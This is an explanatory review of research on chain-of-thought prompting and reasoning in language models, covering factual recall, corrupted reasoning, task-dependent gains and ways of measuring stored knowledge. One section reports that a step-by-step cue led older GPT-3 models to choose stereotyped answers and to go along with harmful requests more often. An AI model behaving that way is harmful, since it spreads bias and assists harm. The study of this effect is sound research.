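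The share of the total gain that comes from computation depends on the measure. When the model used its own reasoning, its single-answer accuracy was 27.9% on 975 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 56.9% on 961 of those from EntityQuestions. Accuracy with the repeated phrase was within two points of both figures, so computation seems to account for most of the gain in single-answer accuracy, though the sets of questions differ slightly. The gap was larger at high k, where content appears to matter more.

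### Related facts and the tenth king of Nepal

On these questions, the model's reasoning tended to list candidate answers, plan searches and recall related facts. It seldom contained logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the related facts make the correct answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. The name comes from psychology, where priming means that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

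They tested this by giving the model the facts without the rest of the reasoning:

1. A language model extracted every self-contained fact from the reasoning.
2. It removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. It removed any statement that linked either the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered again with the remaining facts in view, once with reasoning off and once with the facts in place of its reasoning.

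For each version there was a control with meaningless sentences of about the same length, so extra computation couldn't explain any difference between them.

In one example from the test, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that identified the tenth king and gave the model the other facts with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. Given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

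The list of nine kings makes the question easier, even though it doesn't contain the answer. The model only has to recall who came after the ninth king, and texts about Nepal probably mention successive kings together more often than they number them. This resembles the theorem in *Why think step by step?*, in which a model does better by going through links it has seen in training. The example also involves counting along a list, so it requires more than recalling a single fact.

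On both datasets, the facts did much better than the meaningless text, whether reasoning was on or off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the model's full reasoning with a much shorter list of facts worked just as well. This is good evidence that content matters for recall.

The filter left in some facts that mentioned the correct answer without linking it to the question, and these could have worked as hints. Removing every fact that mentioned the answer reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still did considerably better than meaningless text.

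### When the recalled facts are false

If related facts can help a model reach the right answer, false ones might mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in the 100 reasoning traces for each question. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct, and excluded traces with no facts or with unverifiable ones. A manual check of 20 of these verdicts found no mistakes.

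| Dataset | Correct answers after clean traces | Correct answers after traces with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These figures don't show how much harm the false facts did. A model that knows little about an obscure author will probably both invent facts and get the answer wrong, even if the invented facts don't affect the answer.

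The researchers therefore compared traces with and without false facts for the same question. For each question with at least ten traces of each kind, they plotted the share of correct answers after traces with false facts against the share after clean traces. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. On a line through zero with a slope of 0.84, a question with 50% correct answers after clean traces would have 42% after traces with a false fact.

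This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but not differences between traces. For example, confusing two people with the same name early in a trace could cause both a false fact and a wrong answer. Longer traces also have more chances to include a false fact. Chance can also lower the slope, because a share estimated from as few as ten traces is imprecise, and imprecision on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line.

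Nobody inserted or corrected facts in this experiment, so it can't establish that the false facts caused the errors. A simulation suggests the practical effect was modest. Choosing only traces whose facts were all correct raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Part of that gain came from choosing traces that contained any facts at all.

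### Corrupted steps

Changing the reasoning directly gives better evidence of cause and effect. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models altered beginnings of solutions to GSM8K problems, asked them to finish the solutions, and compared the results with those for the correct beginnings. It used 100 problems for each kind of change.

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more, then gives away half. The corrupted solution gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27, although it had correctly answered 28 when the beginning was intact. In another problem, the corrupted solution gave $7 less than $40 as $89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo, recalculated the amount as $33 and reached the correct total.

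The table shows accuracy in percent with the correct and the changed beginning.

| Model | Arithmetic error | Changed unit | Skipped steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 | 78 → 63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 | 91 → 91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 | 97 → 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 | 98 → 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 | 98 → 98 |

The small models clearly used the text's content, because their accuracy fell sharply when a number in it was replaced with a wrong one of the same length. The strongest models usually noticed the error or reworked the problem. The results for changed units are less reliable, because some questions didn't say which unit the answer should be in.

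Adding irrelevant remarks between the steps lowered scores by only 0.4 points on average. This is weak evidence that models can ignore irrelevant content, because in the published example the padded text still contained the complete solution, so the model only had to copy the answer.

The models in this experiment were continuing a solution that someone else had written. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, instead interrupted nine reasoning models during their own reasoning. They made seven kinds of change, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia, at five points in the reasoning. After each change, the model continued eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

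The models nearly always recovered, though the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered less often. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, and the model wrote that this was "not quite right" and returned to the conditions in the problem. The test included only problems that every model had already solved, so recovery on harder ones may be less reliable.

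Recovering from a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models, and recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph made it at least 53% longer in all nine. Models often began their recovery by expressing doubt, for example with "Wait". When the inserted text had started reasoning about an unrelated topic, adding that word right after the change raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points for the earliest changes. After a wrong step, it raised the share by only about one point, so expressing doubt may help models return to the question more than it helps them find an error.

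Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning did more consistent harm than inserting mistakes. The paraphrases sounded more confident, and the models continued in that style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences instead of the usual 15.3%. Most models also stopped reasoning much sooner. Wording can thus affect the answer by changing how the model continues, even when the facts and steps stay the same.

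Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's reasoning after a change about a third of the way through. QwQ-32B was robust in 97.1% of cases when it continued the smallest model's reasoning, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own. The smallest model was robust in 67.1% of cases when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, only slightly more than the 65.3% when it continued its own. At that point, the ability of the model that finished the reasoning mattered far more than the quality of the earlier reasoning.

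Neither experiment inserted false facts into reasoning about simple factual questions, where recovery could be harder. A model can recover the number of Mark's buttons by rereading the problem, but the question about Nepal gives it nothing to check a wrong list of kings against.

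## Which tasks and models still gain from a reasoning cue

A reasoning cue changes little in a reasoning model, which already reasons before almost every answer. That reasoning may improve the answer a great deal, but the model gets the benefit without the cue.

A cue could still help where a model reasons poorly by default. Developers have trained reasoning models largely on maths and code, where a program can check the answer, so these models may reason too briefly or unhelpfully on other kinds of question. A cue could also help a model whose reasoning mode is off, or an instruction-tuned model that doesn't always reason unprompted.

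### Four reasoning models on facts and maths

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether reasoning models reason as well about facts as they do about maths. They ran four such models with and without the words "think step-by-step". The models answered competition maths problems from MATH and, without documents to consult, factual questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Ma and Hewitt also measured three of the models' performance without reasoning by making them leave their thinking section empty.

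To score the factual answers, a second language model picked one answer from each response, and that answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. This prevented a model from getting credit by listing many guesses. The table gives the percentage correct without reasoning, with the model's default reasoning, and with the cue added.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
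| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 → 12.7 → 12.8 | 6.8 → 7.4 → 7.6 | 65.5 → 64.9 → 64.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 → 55.1 → 56.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 → 28.7 | 71.6 → 85.8 → 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 → 60.1 → 61.2 | 24.6 → 30.7 → 32.0 | 25.9 → 80.9 → 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested → 90.8 → 91.5 | not tested → 57.0 → 58.1 | not tested → 90.4 → 91.6 |

The cue raised all eight factual scores, by 0.8 points on average. The gains were statistically significant only for the three larger models on TriviaQA and for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions. In the three open-weight models, default reasoning added an average of 6.9 points to the factual scores, and the cue added only another 0.7.

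On MATH, the cue lowered the scores of the three open-weight models by 0.5 to 1.0 points, although only Olmo's loss was significant. GPT-5.2, the strongest model, gained 1.2 points, which was also significant and slightly more than it gained on either factual test. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the cue improves recall but not maths, although GPT-5.2's gain contradicts their conclusion about maths.

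The smallest model did no worse on MATH with an empty thinking section. It probably reasoned in its visible answer instead, which an empty section doesn't prevent. Ariel and colleagues found the same weakness in most published baselines.

The prompts in Ma and Hewitt's appendix begin "You will be given a question" and then include the cue in the instruction about the final answer. The cue therefore apparently came before the question, unlike Kojima and colleagues' cue, which came after it. Ma and Hewitt only used the cue before the question, so the same words could have a different effect after it.

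### Training a model to reason about facts

If a few words can improve recall even slightly, training might improve it more. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and the reward depended on the answer and format but not on the reasoning. An exact answer earned the full reward, a response that contained the answer earned half, and the wrong format brought a small penalty.

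For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate the original model's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without a cue. The StrategyQA scores use exact matching.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
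| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

The 9.9-point gain on TriviaQA is nine times the gain from the cue with this model. The smaller gains on tests outside the training data suggest that the model learned something more general than a set of trivia answers, though the gain on SimpleQA was too small to be significant. By default, the model evidently answered factual questions far less well than it could, and a general instruction to think step by step helped little.

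It's less clear that the reasoning improved. The average thinking section on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model switched between Rabindranath Tagore and an "Abdul Hamid" before choosing the latter. The trained model's entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Training may therefore have improved the model's first guess as much as its search for an answer. Running the trained model with an empty thinking section would help separate these two effects.

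After training, the cue raised recall by another 0.6 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on Natural Questions, but lowered the share of exact matches by 1.5 and 3.1 points, perhaps because the model's final answers became wordier. Training on trivia also raised the MATH score from 80.9% to 83.9%, but adding the cue lowered it to 80.4%.

### Gains by type of task before 2025

Reasoning prompts helped mainly on a few kinds of task, even when most models had no special training in reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between reasoning and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking coin flips), 12.3 in maths and 6.9 in logic. The average score across all other categories rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

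The paper's own experiments with 14 models and 20 datasets gave similar results. A reasoning cue added as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but almost nothing on commonsense, language understanding or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that written reasoning helped mostly with the second. Models did better still when they wrote a formal plan and handed it to a symbolic solver, a program that computes the result exactly. A tool would therefore help more than a cue on many of the problems where cues help most.

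Their finding on knowledge questions seems to conflict with GPT-OSS-20B's 15-point gain from default reasoning on TriviaQA. The question format may explain part of the difference. Most of the datasets outside maths were multiple-choice, so the model only had to recognise the right answer, while on TriviaQA it has to produce a name. Reasoning models may also have learned to use their reasoning better.

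Some later tests found smaller benefits even in maths. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports that chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by at most 2.78 points on any benchmark when results from all models were combined. That gain, on a set of arithmetic problems called NumGLUE, was not statistically significant. The baseline was the unmodified question, so the models could already have been reasoning without the prompt.

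For a 2025 report on "the decreasing value of chain of thought in prompting", Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School ran each question 25 times with a single wording of the cue, according to a summary by Ariel and colleagues. The cue helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models.

Ariel and colleagues object that the comparison among models without built-in reasoning uses a loose baseline, which lets models reason unprompted. More capable models do this more often, so they appear to gain less from the cue. Across their 29 open-weight models, each additional point of baseline accuracy on MATH-500 was associated with about 1.07 more points of gain under the strict baseline, but only 0.03 more under the loose one. Both findings can be true. Newer models need the cue less because they reason without it, but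 they still benefit from the reasoning itself at least as much as before.

### Tests on 2026 models

Qwen4-Max, the commercial model in that experiment, shows the same difference outside competition maths. With its reasoning mode off, "Let's think step by step" added 1.4 points on GSM8K over the loose baseline and 6.1 over the strict one. On BIG-Bench Hard, which mixes logic and language tasks, the cue added 8.0 and 16.2 points over the same two baselines. It was still useful there because the model reasoned unprompted less often.

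On HotpotQA, the models received ten Wikipedia passages and had to combine facts from them. The median gain across the open-weight models was only 0.7 points. The current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so a cue can only adjust the reasoning they already do.

Most other recent tests switch a reasoning mode on or off, or limit its length, rather than adding a cue. Their results show how much reasoning helps on each task, which is roughly the most a cue could help by getting the model to reason.

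Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave four models 500 family puzzles in two versions. One used ordinary words, as in "Ben is a parent of Eric", and the other used invented words with definitions, such as "nuk" for "is a parent of". With up to 512 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 84.8% on the invented words and from 72.2% to 83.6% on the ordinary ones. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 99.8% on the invented words and from 98.2% to 99.6% on the ordinary ones. Reasoning helped both models more on the invented words, which they first had to translate into familiar terms.

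Clearer instructions could provide much of the same gain as reasoning. With reasoning off, Gemma 4 31B scored 56.4% on the invented words in a harder set of puzzles, and 91.6% when the prompt listed the 15 possible family relations. A gain from reasoning may therefore partly reflect a prompt that left the expected answer unclear.

An average over tasks can hide large effects in both directions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 12 open-weight vision language models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 13.9 points on counting colours and lowered it by 8.9 points on judging volume, but the average over all tasks changed by only 0.9 points.

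Language tasks show a similar spread:

- **Sentiment.** In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a test of fine-grained emotions. On simpler sentiment tasks, it lowered the score in 36% to 57% of comparisons.
- **Other people's beliefs and intentions.** In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models from the same series on one test, ToMBench, but lost every pairing on another, ToMATO.
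- **Spelling and characters.** *SyntaxBench* (2026) found almost no difference between modes for Gemma 4 31B on four tasks it could already do nearly perfectly. Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when the prompt contained one example.

Gains may vary partly with a model's ability to notice and repair its mistakes. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models were more accurate than instruction-tuned models on four of six benchmarks. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, they recovered from detected errors two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern matching, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often and scored higher.

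### What the extra text costs

The cue is only a few tokens long, and nearly all the extra computation comes from the text it makes the model write. In Ma and Hewitt's trained model, the cue lengthened the reasoning by 11% to 12% on all five tests. On TriviaQA, this added only about 12 tokens per question, but a user would hardly notice the gain of 0.6 points.

Developers now offer a more direct control than a cue, an effort setting that determines how much a model reasons. Where this setting is available, a cue is a weak way to ask for more reasoning. *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek's figures for V4.1-Flash, which averaged 67.1% over eight reasoning benchmarks at effort 25 and 76.3% at effort 100, where it used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. An answer to an AIME problem grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens.

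Sampling more answers is sometimes a better use of tokens than reasoning before each one. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) made reasoning models skip their thinking section and sampled more answers instead. With similar numbers of tokens, this gave a higher pass@k than thinking did for most values of k.

Long reasoning also fails when it reaches the output limit. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, compared an ordinary reasoning prompt with one asking for very terse steps. On 120 maths problems, Phi-4 Mini Reasoning answered 83 correctly with the ordinary prompt and 98 with the terse one, while Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 88 to 56.

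Phi solved 12 more problems when given a similar request for concise reasoning on 60 of the problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The same number went from wrong to right because the model now finished before the limit. On a separate set of 60 problems, doubling the limit cut Phi's average gain from 18.3 points to 6.7. Qwen followed the request for concise reasoning so literally that its median response was about four tokens long, effectively a direct answer, and its score fell by more than 50 points.

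When Pashby allowed only 32 tokens of reasoning, all four models did worse on the invented words than with their reasoning mode off. With the mode off, two of them often worked through the puzzle in their visible answers, and the short limit probably cut this work off.

### Where deliberation lowers accuracy

Reasoning can also make answers worse when the model has enough space for it. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked for such cases among tasks where psychologists had found that people are less accurate when they put their thoughts into words.

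In one of these tasks, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. Half of the new strings did, so guessing would score 50%. The cue lowered accuracy in seven of the eight models that ran both conditions. The table shows five of the eight:

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
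| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset of the problems where GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0%. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole 36.3-point gap.

Reasoning also lowered accuracy at recognising faces in all six vision models, probably because words poorly capture the differences between similar faces. When labels followed a general rule with exceptions, models that reasoned needed up to 331% more rounds to learn the correct labels. These tasks all depend on detail that a short verbal rule leaves out.

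Reasoning did not consistently harm models on three other tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate. For instance, it usually helped models spot logical contradictions, presumably because their training data contain plenty of formal logic. Liu and colleagues therefore treat human performance as a rough guide to where a cue might do harm.

More recent work has found that reasoning can hurt even on tasks that look well suited to it. In the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong and Çakar used more than 23 million logic statements to compare models that reason with models that answer directly. Reasoning helped when the problems were varied and took only a few steps. When the problems were similar and took many steps, models that answered directly scored up to 50 points higher. Tong and Çakar theorize that a long chain of steps dilutes the information the model needs for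 the answer.

Reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct initial answer. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense, found that extended reasoning helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is often wrong, but sometimes hurt performance on questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about the scope of a word. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier findings that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that the best length is shorter for more capable models.

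### Bias and harmful answers

In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022), Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues tested Kojima and colleagues' cue on three instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, using stereotype questions and harmful requests. The stereotype questions gave too little information to answer, so the correct choice was always "unknown" or an equivalent.

The cue reduced unbiased choices by an average of 8.8 points across the three models. In one example, the model was asked whether a Mormon man or a Hindu man had more than one wife. Without the cue, it answered that there wasn't enough information. With the cue, it reasoned that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man. In a sample of 50 such failures from each test, 37% of the reasoning contained invented details based on a stereotype.

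Newer training seemed to reduce this effect. With the cue, text-davinci-002 lost about 18 points on the stereotype tests, while its successor, text-davinci-003, gained about 2 on average but still lost accuracy in a third of the settings. Shaikh and colleagues then added a fixed instruction to treat all groups equally and choose "unknown" when information was lacking. With this instruction, the cue lowered the older model's accuracy by 11.8 points and the newer model's by only about 1.

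Harmful requests gave the opposite result. On 200 such questions, text-davinci-003 discouraged the harmful behaviour in 78% of direct answers but only 25% of answers with the cue. The older model's rate fell only from 19% to 15%, since it already complied with most requests. The cue's position may have contributed to these drops, because the cue opened the answer, where a refusal would normally begin.

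The bias results partly carried over to another model family. Google's Flan models with at least 250 million parameters generally lost accuracy on the stereotype tests when given the cue, by about 5 points on average, while the smallest version gained 13. All these models predate most current safety training, so the effect sizes can't be applied to current models. The results still show that a cue that improves maths can also change other behaviour, and that the change can differ in direction between two versions of a model.

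### Predicting a gain

Ariel and colleagues offer a simple estimate that needs only two quantities. Let w be the share of answers that run past 16 tokens when the prompt asks for the answer alone, and let G be the cue's gain over the strict baseline. Then

expected gain ≈ (1 − w) × G

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 problems (w = 0.79) and gained 16.0 points over the strict baseline (G = 16.0). The estimated gain is therefore (1 − w) × G = 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, compared with an actual gain of 2.7. In maths, 50 questions were enough to measure w reliably. The estimate has the same form as the formula in the earlier worked example, where 1 − w is how much the cue can raise the chance of reasoning and G is how many points reasoning adds.

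The estimate may be slightly too high because models don't skip reasoning at random. In maths, they were more likely to write long answers to harder questions, so the questions where the cue could still add reasoning tend to be easier. The estimate also failed on HotpotQA, where a long answer was often just a long name.

G is most likely to be large when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can write down. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) lists algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games among the tasks that usually benefit, and simple factual questions among those that often gain little or get worse. The TriviaQA results show that factual questions vary, so the type of task is only a first guide. The model also needs enough room to finish its reasoning, and it can gain little on a task where it already scores close to 100%.

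When testing a cue on one's own questions, it helps to count both the answers it corrects and the answers it makes wrong. In one of Zhang and Zhang's comparisons, two reasoning prompts each scored 88 out of 120 with Qwen 2.5 7B, but switching from one to the other corrected ten answers and made ten others wrong.

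## Measuring what a model has stored but does not say

When a model answers correctly only after a generic prefix, the answer must still have come from its weights, because the prefix doesn't change them and "think step by step" contains no information about, for example, the kings of Nepal. But the same is true of any answer a model gives without documents or tools, so this doesn't show that the model had stored that particular fact. To show that, we have to rule out four other explanations.

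| Other explanation | How it raises the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The prefix supplied information | One of its examples mentions the answer or something close to it | Remove everything in the prefix that bears on the question |
| The prefix fixed the answer format | The model already gave the right answer, but not where the scoring program looked | Rescore the same outputs with a program that finds the answer wherever it stands |
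| The prefix allowed a lucky guess | The model used to ramble and now names a candidate | Sample many answers, require a correct majority, and avoid questions with few possible answers |
| The prefix let the model derive the answer | Reasoning combines other facts into one the model never stored | Test the fact with reasoning off, in a context like the one where the model learned it |

A short cue supplies no facts, but a long block of examples might, so it needs checking. The majority rule removes random guesses, but it still counts confident guesses that happen to be right. For example, a model that always names London as an English novelist's birthplace will be right every time about novelists born there.

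Testers should count an answer the model derived by reasoning if they want to know what the model can do, but not if they want to know whether training stored the fact in its weights.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built the WikiProfile benchmark around the last of these controls. The empty shelves of the title are facts a model never stored, and the lost keys are facts it stored but can't reach. Each fact comes from the opening of a Wikipedia article. One is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Six tasks test whether a model has this fact:

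| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's text up to the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | Nearly the same text, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | A question that names both bands and asks for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | A question that names Paterson and Friends Again and asks for the new band | Love and Money |

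The model answers each task eight times, and a second language model marks the answers. The grade for a task q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Partly correct answers and non-answers don't count. Three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four of these others therefore give a grade of 0.75.

A fact is encoded if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the first two tasks, which restore the source context. It is known if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The encoding tasks always run without thinking, a term that here covers both built-in reasoning and reasoning in response to a prompt, because a model that thinks might derive the answer. The four questions run both with and without it. Together, the results place each fact in one of five profiles:

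| Profile | What it means for Love and Money |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | The model can't name Paterson even with the article's text in view, and thinking doesn't get it through all four questions |
| Recall failure | It names Paterson with the text in view, but fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking |
| Direct recall | It names him with the text in view and passes all four questions without thinking |
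| Recall with thinking | It names him with the text in view, but passes all four questions only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | It can't name him with the text in view, but passes all four questions with thinking |

In the last case, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts or made an educated guess, or the two encoding tasks may have missed a stored fact. Calderon and colleagues left out a sixth combination, in which a model knows an unencoded fact without thinking. It occurred in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

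### What 13 models had stored

The benchmark has 2,150 facts, and the experiment collected over 4 million responses from 13 models. The table shows the percentage of facts for six of the models. The last three columns break down the encoded facts.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
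| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

According to Calderon and colleagues' summary, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without thinking. Larger Gemma models stored far more facts than small ones but also had more recall failures, because they could not recall many of the additional facts.

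Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Most models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple-choice, so they could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce.

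In models with built-in reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they didn't know directly, but at most about 20% of the unencoded ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it has stored. The contrast is suggestive, but the strongest models had few unencoded facts to test, only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. Encoded facts are also probably better documented, which would make them easier to infer as well as to recall.

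GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 models had no built-in reasoning, and a chain-of-thought prompt alone made them think, so their results are the most relevant to what a generic cue can do. Based on the table, thinking recovered about 34% of the encoded facts that GPT-4.1 didn't know directly, and 21% of those that the largest Gemma didn't know directly.

In the models with built-in reasoning, thinking made it more likely both that at least one of the eight answers was correct and that nearly all were. In the three larger Gemma models, the prompt made it more likely that at least one answer was correct but less likely that nearly all were. The prompt seems to have made these models try more candidates without getting them to settle on the right one. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The two groups also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that training to reason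 caused the difference.

### How much the definitions contribute

The encoding tasks give the model about a hundred words of the original article, which may be enough for a good guess. The passage on the band Love and Money gives the city, the year and the names of the other three members, so someone who knew the Glasgow music scene might work out the bassist. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select facts that seemed hard to guess from the text. The smallest Gemma encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply reveal the answers, but a stronger model can infer more from the same clues. Testing facts that postdate a model's training would be a useful control, since the model could only guess them. The paper reports no such test. If some of the facts counted as encoded were actually guessed, the paper overstates both how much the models have stored and how often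 they fail to recall it.

The definition of "known" is also stricter than the definition of "encoded". A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four of the others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any of the six tasks, independently of the others. It would count as encoding 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66% (0.9⁴). The 33-point gap would look like a recall problem, even though all six tasks are equally hard. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

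Without thinking, GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of its encoded facts, and both direct questions for 82.9%. Dropping the reverse questions would therefore cut its failures from about 35% to 17% of encoded facts. It is debatable whether reverse questions belong in the definition, since the encoding tasks only ask for the bassist, not the band.

Calderon and colleagues show that their main findings hold at other thresholds, up to a grade of 0.99. However, they apply each threshold to both definitions, so this check doesn't make the definitions equally strict. The evidence for a recall problem is strong, but the exact size of the gap depends on the definitions.

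### Looking for knowledge in internal states

A model's internal states may contain knowledge that doesn't appear in any of its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that lets them compare the two. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers and pair every correct one with every incorrect one. Some method then scores the answers, and knowledge is

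K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score may use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. An internal score may also use the model's internal states. Here the internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than every external score does.

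One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B's sampled answers included "Volvo" and "BMW", and the researchers added "Volvo Buses". The two correct and four incorrect answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs when scored by the probability of generating it, in five by the probability of "True", and in all eight by the probe.

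Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. If the model does know these answers, even pass@1000 would miss that knowledge.

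A probe tests recognition, because someone has to supply the correct answer before the probe can score it. The probe may also rank that answer first by luck, especially when there are few wrong candidates. Ranking all the answers to one question is still better evidence than judging single statements, where a signal of the model's uncertainty could be enough to succeed. In practice, letting the probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

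WikiProfile and the probe may partly measure the same thing. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model could express some knowledge that seems visible only in its internal states if given the right context. Their method also works on commercial models whose internal states are inaccessible. Running both methods on the same facts and models would show how far they agree, but nobody has done this yet.

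Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer another way to avoid relying on a single prompt. They used 16 prompts per case to ask models about uncertain matters, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They inferred one number from some of the answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time.

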